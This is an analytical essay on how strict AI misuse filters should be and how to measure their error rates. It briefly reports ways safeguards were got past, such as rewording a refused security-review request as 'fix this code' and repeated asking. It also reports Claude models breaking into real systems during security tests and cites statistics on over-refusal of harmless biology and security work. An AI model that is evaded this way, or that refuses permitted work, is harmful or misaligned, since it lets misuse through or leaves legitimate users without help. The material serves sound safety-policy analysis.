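A stolen account is hard to spot from single requests, because each one can look normal. Since Fable 5, Anthropic has kept data from its most capable models for 30 days by default, so its software can look for patterns across sessions and accounts. Many banks and hospitals found this hard to accept because they have strict rules about who may see their data.

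Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets a customer store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, according to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software still searches the data for signs of stolen passwords or attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, but the flags go to the customer's reviewers, and nobody at Anthropic has to read them. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases during the autumn, and it wasn't yet generally available in October. In the meantime, some customers can use the models without data retention.

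Letting customers review their own alerts should make false positives less harmful. A bank's security team knows which tests it has scheduled and can dismiss a mistaken flag in minutes, without showing a client's files to an outsider. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts. It also notes that Anthropic doesn't say how long a period its software examines at once, which matters because an attacker could spread suspicious requests over several weeks.

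Customer review works best when missed misuse would harm the customer. A bank has a strong reason to investigate a stolen account, but less reason to report one of its best engineers. A company set up as a front for attackers would ignore the flags. This makes the initial vetting of organisations more important.

### Waiting for approval

The two-day wait for Defense Access is far too long for someone whose network is under attack, though it is short for someone planning next month's work. Red Team reviews take weeks, and customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval. Attackers who use a stolen account or a jailbreak avoid these waits.

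Anthropic reduces the problem by giving people who apply for a higher tier access to any lower tier they qualify for during the review. Organisations can also apply before they need access, but those with no security staff are the least likely to think of it. A more precise default filter would help them more than a faster application process.

The wait can be much shorter if the company has only one simple fact to check. In January 2026, OpenAI began using software to estimate whether each ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. The software bases its estimate on signals such as the user's stated age and the times of day they are active. If it classifies the user as a minor, or the result is uncertain, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as graphic violence and sexual role play. OpenAI said an adult who gets the stricter rules by mistake can restore full access by verifying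 their age through Persona, for example with a selfie.

Adults mistaken for minors can quickly correct the error, so OpenAI can reasonably set a lower threshold for treating someone as a minor. But if the software misjudged even 1% of 100 million adults, a million people would have to choose between proving their age and accepting a teenager's settings. Some will refuse to send a photo of their face to a company they don't know. The check also doesn't correct the opposite error, because a 15-year-old mistaken for an adult has no reason to object.

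### Models that anyone can download

All of these arrangements depend on the developer running the model itself. Once the developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters, and the developer can't tell whether a user is a hospital's security team or a criminal gang.

The Chinese company Moonshot therefore tried to limit what its model could do for any user. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it planned to release for download. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%.

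Removing the material raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. The loss is the same for attackers and defenders, and a defender can't apply to have the skill restored. Either could try to train it back in, given suitable data and enough computing power. But an independent researcher whom both Anthropic and OpenAI have turned away can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and start work the same day, without an identity check.

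## Should the filter that reaches the most people be more lenient or stricter?

Vetted users can get a different filter, but everyone else gets the default. On a powerful model, the default should be strict about a few extreme harms because anyone can use the model, including people who want to cause those harms. The large number of ordinary users is, if anything, a reason for leniency.

### The argument from browsers

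In the dispute over the Norn Labs test, some people defended Google by saying that a blocklist used by billions must almost never be wrong about a legitimate site. The same reasoning seems to apply to AI models:

1. A browser's default blocklist covers billions of people who didn't choose it.
2. A safeguard that covers so many people should rarely block anything harmless, even if it then misses more harmful things.
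3. The filter on a public AI model also covers a huge number of people who didn't choose it.
4. That filter should therefore rarely block a harmless request, even if it then misses more harmful ones.

The second step is the weak one. A browser blocklist does need to be careful with legitimate sites, but only partly because of the number of people it covers. Much of the remaining reason doesn't apply to a misuse filter, which stops people from using a model to harm others.

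People browsing the web have no reason to trick a blocklist, because it protects them from others and they want its warnings to work. A misuse filter is meant to stop users from harming other people, and a user it stops can reword the request and try again. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, describes how the Amazon researchers did this in June with little rewording. Fable 5 had refused to review some code for security issues, so they asked it to "fix this code" instead.

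A misuse filter can't rely on a warning that users can dismiss, because attackers would dismiss it. Honest users therefore can't click past a mistaken block as they could in a browser, which is a reason for the filter to be more lenient than a blocklist.

The other differences favour making the AI filter stricter. A missed phishing page usually harms the people who type in their passwords before someone reports it, while a missed AI request could in the worst case contribute to an epidemic. The AI filter's false positives also tend to do less damage. A shop that Google lists by mistake loses visitors in several browsers and may go out of business. Someone whose request to Fable 5 is wrongly flagged normally gets an answer from a weaker model and can ask another company's model. The main exception is a business that has built its own product on Fable 5, because its customers may leave without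 knowing that a filter caused the problem.

Airport screening is a closer comparison than a blocklist. It covers everyone, almost nobody it checks is dangerous, and a miss could kill people who had no part in the decision. Passengers accept many false alarms because each one usually delays them only a few minutes, and they would not accept as many if each one made them miss a flight.

### Can a filter tell what a request is for?

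A blocklist's operator can also examine the phishing page. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model often doesn't have access to what makes a request harmful. A phishing email may just remind someone of a deadline and ask them to click a link. The harm is on the linked page, which the model isn't shown, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would be ordinary ones about bioengineering.

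They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and blocklists, which they think have gradually become pretty good. That seems generous, since Safe Browsing initially caught only 16% of the new scam sites in the test by Kaur and colleagues.

This argument doesn't by itself favour leniency. If harmful and harmless requests look identical, the filter has to allow all of them or block all of them, and the threshold formula still applies. Suppose one request in 1,000 for a business email comes from a scammer, and helping the scammer is 100 times as bad as refusing an honest user. The filter should allow them all, because the 0.1% probability of harm is below the threshold of about 1%. But suppose one advanced virology request in 100,000 comes from someone planning an attack, and helping that person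 is a million times as bad as refusing an honest user. The threshold falls to about one in a million, and the probability of harm is ten times that, so the filter should block them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar tradeoff in a footnote about sexual images made without the subject's consent. A model can't determine whether the subject agreed, but they think it is worthwhile to refuse all nudes, whereas refusing all emails would be hard to justify. They attribute the difference to how harmful false positives are relative to false negatives in each case.

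*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) replied that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes elsewhere, and that it doesn't help to rule out either. This seems right, and some of the original essay's premises are now out of date. The essay said that information on making pathogens was readily available online and that the hard part was the practical work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give an attacker capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. The essay's point about context has held up better, since Anthropic says that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

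Narayanan and Kapoor also think misuse is much easier to catch afterwards, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each request alone. Catching misuse afterwards works well against a long fraud campaign, where closing the account limits the damage, but it helps much less if a single successful attempt could be catastrophic.

### The case for a lenient default

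The most common argument for a lenient filter comes from people whose harmless work it keeps interrupting. Security researchers complained about Fable 5 within days of its launch, according to a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force security team said Fable ended conversations with a notice that it had flagged a message about cybersecurity or biology. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to write secure code could trigger the fallback, as if any security-related word were enough. Programmers should be asking for secure code, so a filter that discourages such requests could make software less safe.

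Defenders' needs also deserve extra weight because a wrongly refused defender may leave a hospital's network open to attack, so a false positive can harm people who have never used the model. Around 100 security professionals made a similar argument in an open letter in June, writing that the US government's export controls, which took Fable 5 offline, had "taken the best models away from defenders". The signatories included Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. They weren't objecting to Fable 5's filter, but their argument also applies to a strict filter, though less strongly, because a defender who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses much less than one who gets no answer.

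A strict default can also put small companies at a disadvantage, because they find it harder to get trusted access. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Ready (2026) raised a related problem with Fable 5's then-hidden filter on building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic had said the filter would affect only 0.03% of developers, but Ready, who trains models for a small travel app, pointed out that ordinary software companies now use techniques that only AI labs once used. A filter aimed at a few rival labs could therefore catch more and more small businesses even if its rules never changed.

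Others argue that attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) agreed with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that no one can now keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. If so, a strict filter mainly stops people who follow the rules.

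### The case for a strict default

Anthropic has made the most detailed case for strictness. It cites its own tests of Fable 5's biology skills and a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology questions at launch because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic".

This argument depends on the model being open to everyone, since vetting would separate many of the researchers from the attackers. Attackers can also spend as long as they like looking for weaknesses in a public model. The safety margin around Fable 5's cybersecurity filter was meant partly to absorb any small successes they had.

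Mistakes made by a strict filter are also easier to undo. A company can loosen the filter next month, but it can't take back an answer that has helped someone build a weapon. Suiche accepted this argument despite his complaints, and thought that blocking too much at first and loosening later was better than starting too loose. The argument only works if the company does loosen the filter.

Both sides could agree on the formula and still choose very different thresholds. They disagree mainly about how likely a harmful request that the filter misses is to cause a disaster, and whether the attacker could have succeeded without the AI's help.

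### How far behind are open models?

The second of those questions depends partly on open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag behind closed models on a general index of ability by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

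Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew to 93 because a month passed without a better open model. Raschka also notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so open models could trail the labs' best work by more than these figures.

A general score can be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill, especially for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose hacking ability Moonshot had deliberately reduced. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports. The best open model on its index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

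| Model | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | 171 |

They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result when it tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

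The filters on these open models offer little protection. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI found much the same with other open models. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI's testers could usually get it to comply just by asking again a few times.

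There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the attack or dual-use biology tasks it was given. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are both older than Fable 5, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 offered help attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

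In cybersecurity, a strict filter on a new model therefore seems to gain about half a year, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare. That time is valuable if they use it to find and fix vulnerabilities. Because the gain is temporary, a company should probably loosen its filter for each skill once open models match its own model at that skill. The Amazon researchers' method would be an easy case for loosening, because Anthropic found that an open model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

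The best closed models were still well ahead of GLM-5.3 in October, so Uren goes too far in concluding that the debate is moot. But a filter can't easily distinguish requests for exploits that GLM-5.3 could write from requests for ones that only a stronger model could. As long as it blocks both, some defenders will switch to GLM-5.3.

The release of GLM-5.3 was also a rough test of how much harm such models do without effective filters. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had released Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Then a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, "Black October", hit widely used software. Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it.

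Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. A missed request is often only one step towards a successful attack, so the average harm from a miss can be much smaller than the worst case.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to get a model's help with a catastrophe. Each attempt the filter misses has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to $100 billion in harm, so each miss does $10 million of harm on average. A stricter threshold would cut the share of attempts the filter misses from 5% to 1%. That would mean four fewer misses a year, preventing an average of $40 million in harm.

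The stricter threshold would also flag another 0.1% of the service's 365 billion harmless requests, or 365 million a year. If each false flag costs 10 cents, about 12 seconds of someone's time at $30 an hour, they cost $36.5 million a year. At that cost, the stricter threshold is only just worth it, even though it flags about 91 million harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

These figures are all invented. The table changes one at a time:

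| Change | Harm prevented | Cost of extra false flags |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40 million | $36.5 million |
| 10 attempts a year | $4 million | $36.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe | $400 million | $36.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 chance of catastrophe | $400,000 | $36.5 million |
| $1 trillion in harm | $400 million | $36.5 million |
| Misses fall from 5% to 3% | $20 million | $36.5 million |
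| Misses fall from 5% to zero | $50 million | $36.5 million |
| 730 billion harmless requests | $40 million | $73 million |
| 0.01% more harmless requests flagged | $40 million | $3.65 million |
| 1 cent per false flag | $40 million | $3.65 million |
| $1 per false flag | $40 million | $365 million |

The harm a stricter filter prevents is proportional to the number of attempts, the chance of catastrophe, the size of the harm and the cut in the miss rate. The harm from its extra false flags is proportional to the number of harmless requests, the extra share flagged and the harm each flag does. A tenfold error in any of these inputs shifts the balance tenfold, so the inputs people know least about create the most doubt. A company can count its requests and estimate its extra false flags from a sample. But nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in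 a million, and the benefit is a thousand times larger in the first case. People who think Fable 5 gives real help with biological weapons will therefore disagree about the filter with people who think nearly every attacker would fail at the laboratory work, however good the data on the filter's errors.

The answer can also change if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If one in ten of the attackers the filter stops would do just as well with an open model, the benefit drops to $36 million, slightly less than the cost.

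Falling back to a weaker answer makes the stricter threshold much easier to justify. If the weaker answer costs the user 1 cent instead of 10, the stricter threshold is worthwhile even when the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, because it prevents $4 million of harm at a cost of $3.65 million.

The calculation assumes that each attacker tries only once. Suppose instead that 100 attackers each try 20 times, that their chances on each try are independent, and that one success is enough. With a 5% miss rate, about 64 of them get through, and with a 1% miss rate, about 18 do. The stricter threshold now stops 46 more people than the lenient one, instead of four more, and saves about $460 million. But if each attacker can try 500 times, nearly all get through either way, and the saving drops to about $7 million. A strict filter is therefore worth much more if the company also closes the accounts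 of people who keep trying.

The cost also depends on who gets the false flags. A billion users sharing 365 million flags a year evenly would each get one about every three years, but if the flags all fell on a million biologists, each would get one every day. Ten cents per flag would then probably be too low an estimate, because constant interruptions can make a tool useless for a whole project. At $1 per flag, the cost would be about nine times the benefit.

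### What more users do to the balance

If a service doubles in size and the number of attackers doubles too, the stricter threshold saves $80 million and costs $73 million, so it is still worth using. But people planning a catastrophe are rare and determined, and they will probably look for a suitable model whether it has ten million users or a billion. If the service doubles by adding schoolchildren and office workers, there may still be only 100 attempts. The stricter threshold then costs $73 million and still saves only $40 million.

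So growth in ordinary use is a reason to loosen the filter slightly. But suppose a small company offers an equally powerful model to anyone, and it has a hundredth of the traffic but attracts the same 100 attempts. The stricter threshold then costs $365,000 and saves $40 million. A small service like this should be stricter than a popular one, but it may have less money to build a good filter and more need to attract customers.

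Opening a model to the public is a reason for a stricter filter, unlike adding ordinary users to one that is already public. A company that serves only 1,000 vetted organisations may face one attacker or none, but once anyone can sign up, it may face all 100. This reason applies only to harms so severe that a handful of attackers matter more than all the other users.

### Four kinds of harm

One strictness setting for a whole model would therefore be a mistake. Reach has different effects on different subjects:

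| Subject | Whom a miss can harm | Whom a false positive can harm | Effect of wide reach on the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biological misuse | Possibly millions of people who never used the model | Researchers, and patients who need their treatments | Stricter |
| Cyber work | Owners and users of the systems attacked | Defenders, and people whose systems stay vulnerable | Stricter for the most advanced attacks, more lenient for routine security work |
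| Self-harm | Mainly the user | People looking for support or information | Stricter about offering help, more lenient about refusing to talk |
| Offensive language | Whoever reads it | People discussing their own lives, and writers | More lenient, with settings that users can change |

The case for a strict default is strongest for severe biological misuse, because the worst harm is enormous and vetting can restore access for some of the specialists who lose it. But the filter should be strict only on the dangerous subjects. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Fable 5's blocking of harmless biology became a running joke, with one observer saying it still wouldn't explain how babies are made. A filter that also blocks questions about symptoms and school biology adds millions of false positives without stopping many more attackers.

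In cyber work, both errors can harm people outside the conversation. Missing a harmful request can help someone break into a hospital, and blocking a legitimate one can stop the hospital's security team from finding the weakness first. Harmful requests make up a larger share of the total than in biology, because there are many more cybercriminals than people trying to start an epidemic. But most cyberattacks do limited damage, and open models already provide much of the help. The filter should therefore allow code review, patching and most vulnerability searches by default. It should be strict about complete attacks that only the newest models can carry out, and relax those limits as open models catch up.

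A self-harm filter is more like a browser blocklist because it mainly protects the user. But someone in a crisis may not be able to judge the risk, and the service may not know whether the user is a child. The right threshold depends on the action. If missing someone at risk is 1,000 times as bad as showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it, the model should offer the number whenever the probability of risk is above about 0.1%. Refusing to continue the conversation is much harsher. If doing that to someone who isn't at risk is 50 times as bad as showing them an unnecessary helpline number, the threshold for refusing rises to nearly 5%.

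Even that threshold is probably too low for a refusal, because the formula assumes that a correct flag prevents the harm. Someone who is thinking about suicide may be worse off if the model stops answering. A default with wide reach will affect many people in this position, along with nurses, worried parents and novelists. It makes sense for the model to offer help readily and keep talking, while still withholding instructions for suicide.

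The case for strictness is weakest for offensive language. Someone who asks a model for a crude joke has usually chosen to read it, and a miss rarely does lasting damage. A default that covers many countries also has to serve people who disagree about what is offensive, and its mistakes can fall repeatedly on the same groups, as Perspective API's early mistakes did. A school can choose a stricter setting for its own pupils. The case is stronger for threats and harassment aimed at a particular person, but the model often has no information about where a message will end up, while the platform that delivers it can see who receives it and how many others that person has received.

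## How can error rates be measured and adjusted in live use?

The break-even calculation used assumed miss rates of 5% for one threshold and 1% for another. A real operator has to estimate these rates. False positives are fairly easy to measure, but misses are hard to count, and for the rarest harms no test of practical size gives a precise estimate.

Suppose a filter checks ten million requests a day and flags 5,000. Reviewers read a random sample of 400 flagged requests and judge 380 of them harmless. About 95% of the flags are wrong, so the filter produces roughly 4,750 false positives a day, a false-positive rate just under 0.05%. A small team could review that sample in a few days.

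A filter's measured false-positive rate depends on what the reviewers count as harmless. When Tasawong and colleagues had people label prompts from Southeast Asia, the labellers disagreed more about cultural subjects, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family, than about general ones. The researchers added a third label, "sensitive", and counted sensitive prompts as safe. If they had counted them as harmful, the same filters would have had different measured false-positive rates.

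Now suppose the filter also missed 100 harmful requests that day. Nothing in the records distinguishes them from the rest of the 9,995,000 requests it let through, and the people who sent them won't complain. Reviewers who read 10,000 of those requests at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding even one harmful request. They would find more by reading the requests that scored just below the threshold, but they would still miss the harmful ones that scored much lower.

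### Looking for misses

An operator can plant known harmful requests and count how many the filter catches. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on scanning records of AI agents for rule violations, recommends testing on about 100 known violations to get a useful estimate of the catch rate.

If the filter catches 90 of 100 planted harmful requests, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. Finding 100 real harmful requests by random sampling would mean sampling about ten million requests if one in 100,000 is harmful.

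Testers usually write the examples themselves, and these may be easier to catch than what attackers send. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) states that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

Red-teaming gets closer to real attacks, but it measures the effort needed to evade safeguards more than their miss rate. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes an imaginary developer that estimates this effort and uses it in a model of how much the AI would help attackers. The estimate also goes out of date. Anthropic warned in May 2025 that the effectiveness of its safeguards might shift as attackers and defenders adapted to each other.

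The remaining option is to search old traffic, which works only if the operator kept it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for about 50,000 contractors. No flagged exchanges reached a reviewer. Anthropic later had to run Claude Sonnet 5 over the raw transcripts to look for what the filters would have caught.

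A later search can miss cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but overlooked a set that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first stage that used little compute picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious.

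Finding the four known cases again is a useful but limited check, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

### The rule of three

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting the probability of no failures in n trials to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives roughly 3/n, which is called the rule of three. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1% after 300 trials with no failures and about 0.1% after 3,000. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

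The rule also applies to false positives. *The First Positive* (2022) considers a medical test with no false positives in 13,000 trials, for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. If the true false-positive rate is zero, every positive result is correct. If the rate is one in 13,000, only 4.9% are correct, and at the rule's upper bound of three in 13,000, about 1.7% are. When harm is that rare, a test on 13,000 harmless requests with no false positives is therefore not enough to estimate what share of a filter's flags will be correct.

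Finding no failures also means little if the testers wouldn't have noticed one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that before applying the rule, readers of drug trials should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For an AI filter, the equivalent question is whether the people grading the answers could recognise a useful step towards a weapon.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many prompts a test needs if none of them produces a harmful answer:

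| What the clean result should achieve | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this harm rate would pass by luck less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds shift tenfold towards the safer hypothesis | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds shift a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The last two rows compare the hypothesis that the harm rate is the one at the top of the column with the hypothesis that it is half as high. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. That is plenty for a harm that occurs in 1% of answers but far too few for one that occurs in 0.01%.

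Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more prompts than measuring the rate of one. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%.

All of these numbers hold only if the prompts are independent, and they often aren't, because testers write many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 variations and their results are only weakly correlated (0.1 on a scale up to 1), 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. As a rough guide, the upper bound on the error rate after a test with no errors then rises from 0.6% to 2%.

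Kaur also assumes a fixed rule for what counts as harmful. To apply the result to live use, the developer must also assume that the test prompts resemble what users will send. If a model recognised the test and behaved better during it, the result would not apply to live use, however many prompts the test had.

When an expert tries 100 prompts, adapting each to the last answer, the whole campaign counts as one trial. It can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much for a harm rate of 0.1%. But the developer has to know both percentages. Measuring the first requires trying the campaign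 on a system already known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report that percentage.

### Per exchange, per session or per person?

A false-positive rate of 0.05% per exchange sounds tiny. Over a session of 100 exchanges, if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Someone who has a session like that every working day would have about a 63% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once in a month. So the 0.05% for Anthropic's weapons filter and the "fewer than 5% of sessions" for Fable 5 at launch could in principle describe equally intrusive filters, even though the figures look a hundredfold apart. They probably don't, but outsiders can't convert one figure into the other without knowing how long a typical session is.

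The error rate per session also depends on whether errors are independent. If they cluster, they affect fewer sessions but do more damage in each. In an extreme case, the filter blocks every exchange in one session out of 2,000 and makes no errors in the rest. The rate per exchange is still 0.05%, but the rate per session is now also 0.05%, and a few people can't use the model at all.

Misses have the same problem. Kaur points to the model card for Claude 2, a model from 2023, in which four of 328 prompts (1.2%) produced at least one response that Anthropic judged harmful. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses could have been harmful, or 0.2% to 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per response, because it measures how often the responses they receive are harmful.

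### Who is behind the average?

An average error rate can hide errors that affect a particular group, such as protein designers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, May 2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts. A third concerned harmless human proteins, a third borderline ones, and a third proteins with both peaceful and dangerous uses. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

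Those aren't pure false-positive rates, because a developer might intend the model to refuse the dangerous third. But a model that refused 94.6% of all prompts must have refused more than 80% of the harmless third, even if every prompt it answered was harmless. If one request in 10,000 on a service is about harmless protein design, refusing every such request adds only 0.01 percentage points to the service's false-positive rate.

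The overall refusal rate was also a poor guide to which models were better at distinguishing dual-use prompts from harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability by subtracting the share of harmless prompts refused from the share of dual-use prompts refused. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference but ranked seventh in overall refusals. The difference for Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions because it refused more harmless prompts without refusing more dual-use ones.

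Error rates can also vary with language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), false positives rose significantly for seven filters in Turkish, five in German and none in French.

The false-positive rate of five small general-purpose filters rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points in Swahili and Amharic, but the effect varied by filter. Two became more likely to block, while another mainly missed more harmful items. An operator therefore has to test its own filter in each language.

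A filter's average error rate can also change because the mix of records it is tested on changes. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tested a defence against instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. The defence wrongly flagged 11.7% of harmless records on average, but the rate was 19.9% for records in their original form and 3.2% for those with extra text wrapped around them. Including more of the wrapped records in the test would have lowered the average.

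One remedy is to report both the usual average and one that gives every group equal weight, as Goehausen and Sousa do for their 16 sets of test data. A large gap between the two shows that the filter does better or worse on the smaller groups. But measuring the error rate for a small group precisely requires a large sample from that group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug researchers also apply the rule of three to subgroups by age and sex. If a test of 10,000 harmless requests includes only 30 in Burmese and the filter flags none of those, the upper bound on the error rate for harmless Burmese requests is still about 10%.

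A company often doesn't know its users' professions, but it can count flags per account and look at the 1% of accounts with the most. If those accounts get half of all flags, reviewers should check a sample of them first, because they will include both attackers and legitimate users such as virologists.

### Running a filter silently

An operator can let a new filter score live traffic without acting on the scores, so that reviewers can estimate its false positives before it blocks any users.

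Silent running also makes it easier to compare a new filter with an old one. Suppose the two disagree on 300 requests out of a million. Reviewers need to read only those 300 to learn how many more or fewer errors of each kind the new filter makes, because both filters make the same decision on the other 999,700.

This doesn't show how people will react to being blocked, though. Attackers have no reason to reword a request that got through, so the new filter will probably look better at catching attackers than it will be once it starts blocking.

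### Two faulty updates

The next precaution is to release the filter to a small share of users first. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it started running a classifier for nuclear weapons questions on a limited amount of Claude traffic, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). It developed the classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Two accidents with security software show what staged release guards against.

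On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows, as a virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the software removed or quarantined the file, and many of these computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. The false positive rate across all the harmless files McAfee checked was close to zero, but this error made computers running the affected version of Windows unusable.

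On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and grounded flights around the world. The update made CrowdStrike's software read past the end of a list in memory, which crashed Windows. This was not a false positive, because the software hadn't judged anything harmful. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had installed it.

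Silent running could have caught McAfee's mistake, since thousands of computers would have reported the same Windows file as a virus. It would not have helped CrowdStrike, because the software crashed before it could produce a result. Staged release would have limited the damage in both cases. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to a random 1% of its customers' computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its program but sent updates of this kind to everyone at once. It promised to stage those too.

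The first stage of a rollout has to be large and varied enough to include the people a filter will harm. To have a 95% chance of including at least one account with a problem that affects one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 accounts chosen at random. Starting with English-speaking customers would reveal nothing about how the filter handles Burmese. Someone also has to watch for errors, because a weaker answer is easier to overlook than a crashed computer, and a biologist who gets one may just go to another company.

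Waiting also leaves everyone outside the first stage without the new protection. A delay of a few days rarely matters for a routine improvement, but if attackers are already using a universal jailbreak, the operator may have to shorten the stages to hours.

### Separate thresholds and appeals

A company that uses one classifier in several products can give each product its own threshold. A coding tool and a homework helper receive different requests, so the same score can mean a different probability of harm in each. Goehausen and Sousa check for this by calculating the threshold that each of their data sets would need to produce the same false-positive rate. If those thresholds are far apart, a single threshold will be badly set for some of the data. They also warn that choosing a threshold and measuring its results on the same data makes the filter look slightly better than it is.

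Separate thresholds make less sense for the most severe harms. If the same model is available through both products, an attacker will pick the one with the looser filter.

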